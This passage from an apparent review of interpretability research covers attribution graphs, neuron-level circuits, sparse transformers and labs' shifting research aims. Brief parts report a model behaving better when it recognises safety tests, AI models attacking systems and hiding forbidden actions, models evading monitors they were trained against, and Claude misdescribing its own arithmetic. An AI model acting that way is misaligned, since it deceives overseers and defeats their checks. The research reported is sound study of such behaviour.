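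Because a replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time would be a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt in two ways. They add error terms equal to the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs, and they fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. These corrections force the outputs to match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

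### Drawing and pruning the graph

With attention and normalisation fixed, one feature's influence on another is the first feature's strength times a weight. A feature's total input is the sum of these contributions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature receives 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a "capital" feature and 0.8 from an error term. Its total input is then 4.0, of which 50% comes from "Texas", 30% from "capital" and 20% from the error term, which cannot be interpreted.

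An attribution graph shows all such influences on one prompt, and even a short prompt can produce millions of them. To find those that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the size of each influence and scale the inputs to each feature so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the total influence of each item on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The first term counts direct influences, the second counts routes with one intermediate step, and so on. A feature that supplies 60% of the input to "Texas" would have an influence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on "say Austin" through that route. The researchers then delete the items with the least influence on the answer.

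The default setting removes about nine tenths of the items in a graph and leaves a graph that explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The completeness score measures how much of the important input comes from features and words instead of error terms. On a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 items, 0.70 for one with 55, and 0.58 for one with 27.

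Researchers then manually group features with similar roles and label the groups. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they test it in the original model by suppressing or strengthening a group and checking whether other groups and the output change as predicted.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt reads "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised an association between the two cities.

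The graph contains both routes. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". There is also a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". Interventions on the original model supported the two-step route:

| Change to the model | What it then answered |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | Words that are not capitals |
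| Replace "Texas" features with "California" features | "Sacramento" |

The interventions also showed how the features affected one another. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, while suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. The California features came from a prompt about Oakland, so the researchers in effect moved the intermediate result of one calculation into another. This resembles the patching experiments that tested variables in Alpaca and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, except that Lindsey and colleagues didn't have to specify the algorithm first.

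### Adding 36 and 59

Given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the rough size of the answer and its last digit along parallel routes. One route adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95.

Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle, such as the one for "6 plus 9", lookup-table features, and they show why a model needs something like them. A feature's input is a sum of one contribution from each number, say p(a) + q(b), and the feature is active when this is above a threshold. For any such feature,

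[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

If both brackets on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. A feature that detected every sum equal to 5 in a single step would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model has to recognise particular combinations first and then merge them, so this calculation has ordered steps, as an algorithm should.

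Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit, while the tens digit stayed the same. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The two routes are therefore fairly separate, but the account doesn't predict every detail. Ameisen and colleagues describe the whole process as a "graph of heuristics", in which rough rules feed into more precise ones. This description draws on both rival accounts of arithmetic in open models.

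The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. One citation was to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, so the volume's year was 1959 plus 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year to 1998. The model therefore uses the same feature far outside the arithmetic prompts on which the researchers found it. Researchers have not yet explained how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

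When asked how it had got 95, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the graph shows no such procedure.

### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

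Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break made the model write a line ending in "habit" instead, and earlier words in the line changed to suit the new ending. The intervention worked only at that position. When the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. This is good evidence that the planned word helps determine the line. It is less clear how often the model plans, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

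### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only the successes, and say that even these descriptions capture a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The case studies are therefore good evidence that particular mechanisms exist in a commercial model, but we can infer little from them about how much of the model is this easy to interpret.

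In more systematic tests on pairs of features, one feature's influence on another, as calculated from a graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effect of removing the first feature on the strength of the second. The replacement model also predicted the effects of an intervention reasonably well one layer later, but errors built up over many layers, and its predictions of the size of the effects became very unreliable.

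Error terms can hide nearly all of the model's computation on unusual text. When a user asked for a harmful program in scrambled spelling and Claude refused, almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace why it had refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although their inactivity may explain the model's answer. For instance, when a question mentions someone famous, features for the name suppress others that would make the model say it can't answer. Ameisen and colleagues found this only by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

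Unlike the IOI circuit, the graphs don't explain attention patterns but take them as given. When an induction head continues a repeated "Aunt" with "Sally", for example, a graph shows that "Sally" occurred earlier but not why the head attended to it. On the Mary sentence, a graph would presumably connect the earlier "Mary" to the answer but leave out how the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, which is the core of the 2022 explanation. Ameisen and colleagues had the same difficulty with multiple choice, where the graph missed how the model recognised the right answer.

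The other loss is generality, since each graph covers a single prompt. Combining graphs is difficult partly because features are often narrower than the concepts that interest researchers. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. The weights between features do apply to every prompt. They were mostly readable for addition but usually hard to interpret elsewhere, partly because of interference between features that are never active together.

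### Attention, and the same prompt in open models

The graphs are hard to extend to attention because an attention score depends on pairs of features, one at each of two positions. With about a hundred active features at each position, there are about 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. Anthropic published an update on this problem in April 2025, a month after the original papers.

The method that Franco and colleagues used to trace IOI prompts explains attention but not the MLP layers. They applied it to the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B, which also answers "Austin". In the trace, information about "state" moves to "containing", and a later head matches "containing" with "Dallas". A Claude graph would treat these movements as fixed. But some of the automatically written labels, such as "predictable continuations", are too vague to identify a step in the reasoning.

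This method also gives a rare comparison of circuit size for single prompts. On IOI, circuits averaged 85 components and 154 connections in GPT-2 small, and 87 components and 215 connections in Gemma-2 2B, which has about 20 times as many parameters. The circuits explaining attention on one sentence thus grew far less than the model did. However, far fewer of Gemma's signals had a describable meaning.

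Outside researchers can't repeat the Claude experiments because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights. They can build similar graphs for an open model with *circuit-tracer*, a free software library, if someone has already trained transcoders for that model. The research group Transluce found a way to repeat the Dallas study without transcoders.

### Circuits of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, first published in November 2025, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Transluce questioned whether neurons had ever been tested fairly. They pointed out that earlier comparisons had mostly used the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output. The layer's hidden units are a better choice because, unlike the output numbers, each passes separately through a non-linear function, which gives training a reason to align meanings with single units.

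On the verb task in Llama-3.1 8B, circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. RelP, a different way of estimating importance, closed the remaining gap. It doesn't change the model's predictions, but it calculates gradients as if each non-linear step were multiplication by a fixed number. For example, Llama's activation function is x · σ(x), and RelP holds σ(x) at its current value. RelP needs one backward pass, whereas the integrated gradients in the comparison needed ten.

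With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, out of roughly 459,000 at each token position. The 1,500 neurons in the study by Marks and colleagues are therefore weak evidence about neurons in this sense, though the model was also different. Neurons also have no error terms, because they are parts of the model itself. But the test replaces only neurons and leaves the attention heads running, while the IOI study replaced only attention heads and left the neurons running.

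Arora and colleagues then studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons that represent the intermediate steps, such as the one from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by strengthening or weakening them. A different team therefore found the same two steps in another company's model, using neurons rather than transcoder features, which makes it less likely that the Texas step in Claude was a product of the transcoder.

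### Are neurons already readable?

How well we can understand a circuit of 200 neurons depends on how well we can understand its neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are interpretable. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In*, which had presented a car feature spread across dog neurons as a case of superposition. Cammarata now considers that a misreading, because no later neuron recovers the car from the combination. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features that help deep layers learn. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were interpretable, compared with 99 to 100% in the retrained version.

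For language models, the essay draws on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, that treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". By Cammarata's estimate, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on how one job is defined. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata regards this as sensible growth from a single starting point, but someone who wanted a label to predict when the neuron fires might count two jobs.

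In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more precise tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts that process each token, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They then looked at which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

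AI agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict strong activations token by token, well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The second test is much harder, because a broad topic label is often enough to separate relevant passages from random ones.

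Later in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published related findings from Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked mainly at what a neuron contributes to the output, rather than what makes it fire. They used the J-lens, a tool that translates a vector inside the model into words by averaging gradients over many tokens. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both when it fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it fires for the apostle and Gospel author John. Without this shared output, the two inputs look unrelated.

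A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one use, since a neuron could contribute different things on different occasions. The readings also depend on the quality of the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the lens's average, and they built an improved version.

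Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the neurons they chose to detect harmful text did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

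### Readable parts and small algorithms

The Goodfire results drew two sceptical replies within weeks. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the claims were based on. Explanations are most useful where a model might behave unexpectedly, so this pseudonymous writer wanted tests on gibberish, on prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. The scrambled request that Claude's attribution graph failed to explain suggests that such texts can be much harder to explain.

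The other reply measured how many neurons a model needs. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and counted the neurons that each had to keep on every token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper. In the four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

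| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The reply also found that the Goodfire test had left untouched an expert in Qwen3.6 that processes every token. With that expert included, the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%.

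Even if every one of the 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma model had a perfect ten-word description, describing what the model does on one token would take nearly three million words. Each neuron's description would be readable, but the whole would fail the requirement that a person can follow it.

However, this count is for preserving nearly all of a model's predictions on general text, and an explanation of one behaviour can leave out most of those predictions. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons because their task concerned the difference between a singular and a plural verb. Everything that both versions of a sentence share, including the fact that a verb comes next, stayed at its average value. Similarly, the 26 heads in GPT-2 small never explained why the model predicts a name at all. One behaviour can therefore have a small circuit even if a description of the whole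 model would be enormous.

Labelling even 200 neurons does not identify an algorithm, because an algorithm needs an order of steps. Researchers had also labelled most of the important arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B without finding such an order. The order has to come from the connections. Ameisen and colleagues report that even their pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Lindsey and colleagues write that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms would require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", even for simple prompts.

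Researchers produced the short chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin by sorting many features into a few groups by hand. One of the "Texas" features, for example, responds to text about the state's laws and government. Its legal focus doesn't matter on the Dallas prompt, so the researchers could group it with the other Texas features, but they might have to separate it for a question about legislation. The interventions show that the groups behave as the chain predicts on this prompt, which supports an algorithm at that level, but they don't provide a rule for grouping features on a new prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways of grouping features, and none could replace human judgement.

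## Sparse training and the laboratories' change of aims, 2025 to 2026

It is hard to turn an ordinary model's connections into a short list of steps, and from late 2025 researchers responded to this problem in two ways. A team at OpenAI trained new models so that their circuits would be small. Teams at Google DeepMind and later Anthropic kept studying ordinary models but stopped treating complete decomposition as their main goal.

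### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to every channel of the residual stream (each number in the vector). Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't spread a concept over many channels, so training favours giving each concept its own channel.

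To see whether sparse training made circuits smaller, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task they trained a mask that removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A node is a single neuron or channel, much smaller than an attention head. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

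The researchers froze each removed node at its average value over all the training data. This test is stricter than the 2022 test of the IOI circuit, which used averages over sentences containing three names.

### Closing a quotation mark

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one too. The circuit that handles this has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

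1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer become active. One has a positive value for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's signal, which raises the logit of the matching mark.

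This circuit meets the four requirements for a small, identifiable algorithm better than the IOI circuit does. It is small enough to draw on one page, and it includes MLP neurons, which the 2022 account left unexplained. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network. But some of its nodes also respond to other things in the training data, and the task is simpler than IOI because a single earlier token determines the answer.

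A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. The average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets, as these invented figures show:

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
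| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.15, the model would treat the long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this error and found it in the unpruned model. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. These successful predictions are better evidence than a score after pruning.

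The researchers analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each. Even among these, the bracket circuit was much less self-contained than the one for quotation marks. Its main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the description leaves out have another 1,217.

### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

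In a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao compares these circuits with the 2022 IOI circuit. The IOI circuit needed more than two dozen whole heads, each with 64 channels, while the sparse circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and channels. Gao concedes that training new models makes the comparison harder. This caveat is important, since the IOI result was impressive partly because nobody had designed GPT-2 small to be easy to explain.

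A small circuit in a sparse model shows that a short procedure for the task exists and that training can find it. An ordinary model might use the same procedure in a more tangled form, or a different one, as networks trained on modular addition do. Gao and colleagues tried to link the two kinds of model by training sparse models together with "bridges", which translate activations between a sparse model and an existing ordinary one at every layer. They also trained the sparse model so that mixtures of the two, with some layers from each, predicted the same text as the ordinary model.

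They then changed a single channel in the sparse model, the one for the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the ordinary model represents and uses the type of mark, but are weaker evidence that the two models follow the same steps, because training had already pushed their activations to match.

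The bracket error is a more independent link, because ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists and no bridge was involved. But other ways of estimating depth might also fail on long lists.

### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

Pruning can produce a misleading circuit even in a sparse model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on short English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks, with mixed results on the third. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which a man's name should lead to "is" and a woman's name to "when". The model had never learned this rule, yet about 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she" correctly.

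The search for rival IOI circuits in GPT-2 small had no such control. Drori's result suggests that a circuit's size is somewhat informative, because the real task needed fewer nodes. But 30 nodes is still few, so a small circuit that performs well may not be one that the model uses.

Drori also used a simplified IOI task, in which a model reads a sentence such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" and should continue with "her". Every prompt used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Choosing the opposite gender fails when both people are the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such prompts, so it must have used the first name. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that got these prompts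 almost entirely wrong.

Drori acknowledges that the criticism applies more to the pruning than to sparse training. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but suspects that using their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, would have been more faithful. With averages, even the choice between "he" and "she" needed about 100 nodes. In a reply to Drori, a researcher who works on splitting weights into simpler parts suggested removing random or deliberately difficult subsets of the unused nodes. Removing all of them at once allows the pruning to select nodes whose effects happen to cancel out.

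Researchers might avoid some of these problems by explaining the weights directly. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models, including Pythia-70M. Zero weights need no explanation, so they and the explained nonzero weights together make up a large share of a sparse model's parameters.

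### Interference weights

An ordinary model has no such zeros, and many of its weights may serve no purpose. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied this problem at Anthropic. Features affect one another through the residual stream. In the simplest case, if feature i writes along the direction dᵢ and feature j reads along the direction eⱼ, the weight between them is

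w(i → j) = eⱼ · dᵢ

Superposition makes these directions overlap, so even unrelated features have nonzero weights between them. Turner and colleagues call such a weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

Interference makes it hard to read an algorithm from a model's weights because some of the apparent steps never happen. For example, a feature for French cooking might have a large weight to a feature for Python errors, but if no text activates both, the model never uses that connection. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many weights between features went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active together.

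To find such weights, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and split it into weights between tokens, positions, features and output logits. They scored each weight on its effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's outputs, and its helpfulness, which is how much it improves or worsens the predictions. A large weight with almost no effectiveness is irrelevant, and one with negative helpfulness is harmful. In an earlier toy model whose intended circuit was known, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to that circuit.

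Explaining a model by its weights is attractive because the weights are the same in every context. But these scores depend on the texts they are calculated on, so a weight that matters only in rare situations could look like interference. The method therefore doesn't fully avoid the problem that circuits depend on the chosen prompts.

Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models compress features in the residual stream, where the need is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If that is right, researchers could label most neurons correctly and still not know which of the weights between them matter.

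### Google DeepMind's change of aim

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, had already become pessimistic about full reverse-engineering. In September 2025, Robert Wiblin summarised an interview in which Nanda described the field's most ambitious vision as probably dead. On 1 December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had changed direction. They now choose problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on tasks with a clear outcome, such as finding a goal other researchers have hidden in a model. The team includes people who worked on copy suppression and automatic circuit discovery, so its disappointment with earlier progress comes partly from first-hand experience.

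Some of the team's reasons are evidence about whether models can be decomposed. Sparse autoencoders leave a reconstruction error that shows no sign of disappearing, and larger ones find concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. Self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret, and superposition can extend across layers. Current models also use tools and work over many turns, so their algorithms are more complicated than those behind a single prediction. The team also saw no signs that specially trained interpretable models would become cheap enough for leading systems.

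The team had also tested whether features were useful, expecting classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Nanda and colleagues now think that networks have some legible structure, which explains the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. If they are right, a circuit such as the one for IOI could correctly describe the legible part and still leave out much of what the model does. They add that their change of direction doesn't depend on this view.

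Another reason is that they think artificial general intelligence is likely enough to arrive within two to five years that they especially value research that will be useful by then. They also believe that interpretability researchers can help with safety without a complete explanation.

Their main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests. The model was good at recognising tests, so researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues note that the direction could itself have contained concepts that encourage misbehaviour, though they doubt it. The case shows that partial understanding can be useful, but it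 gives no evidence on whether the model uses a small algorithm to recognise tests.

### Anthropic's change of aim

Complete decomposition had long been the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

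Much of Lindsey's case is about urgency. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Claude and other AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

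Lindsey also says that decomposing a model into a complete account of its mechanisms has proved difficult. Progress has been easier on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses these tools in monitoring, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team still plans basic research on how models think and generalise.

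Neither decision is strong evidence that models don't run small algorithms. A team that wants results within 18 months would make the same choice if such algorithms existed but took ten years to find. The technical obstacles are better evidence, but they mostly show that current methods can't recover a complete explanation, which may still exist.

### The case for continuing

Other researchers still want to explain whole networks. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, a guide to research in this area, describes the hope that a mechanical understanding would let people predict what a model will do in new situations and change its goals safely. Leo Gao similarly argues, in an essay published four days after DeepMind's announcement, that knowing the mechanism could distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour, such as that a model is cooperating or that it is only pretending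 to. He adds that it might also reveal when a safety method that works on current models will fail on later ones.

Gao also argues that full reverse-engineering has measurable goals. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with those predicted from its written description and check whether the model still performs well, and they can test circuits by causal scrubbing. Gao reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, and sees this as leaving plenty of room for measurable progress. The zero scores also suggest that the field was still far from a full explanation three years after the IOI result.

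Gao plans to explain a small model completely, look for recurring patterns and use them to make the next model easier to explain. An interpretable GPT-1 could then help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2. This doesn't require sparse training to work on the largest models. The plan would work best if mechanisms recur between models, and for IOI the evidence that they do is mixed.

One reader questioned what "full understanding" could mean, arguing that a model contains too much detail about the world for anyone to hold a complete explanation in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, since a perfect answer requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that would change it. If a well-supported but imperfect answer is enough, the ambitious goal starts to look like the pragmatic one. The reader added that self-repair and negative heads, which both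 appear in the IOI circuit, make even imperfect answers hard to establish.

Another reader defended the ambitious goal because simpler monitoring methods may stop working. If developers train a model against a monitor's warnings, the model may learn to avoid the warnings without changing its behaviour. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade, and might be achievable with ten years of work and extensive help from AI. Cammarata, who now thinks the outlook is far better than many feared, also wants AI agents to test explanations on a large scale.

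Another objection is that research aimed at measurable benefits misses important discoveries. One critic, commenting on DeepMind's announcement, pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. Nanda and colleagues accept that this may be right and report some disagreement within their own team. But they think curiosity-driven research already attracts enough people, so one more researcher would usually do more good working on a practical problem.

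*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that the practical standard can distort research. Methods that examine a model's internals have to compete with easier ones such as prompting, and only work that wins that comparison survives, even if it explains little. The essay also warns that tools for translating activations into text can describe thoughts the model never had.

Circuit research can still meet the DeepMind standard, under which a correct prediction about an intervention is a useful result. Much of the work on IOI would qualify. But Nanda and colleagues ask for a stronger justification for work on a model as small as GPT-2 small, since its quirks may not generalise to the systems they most want to understand.
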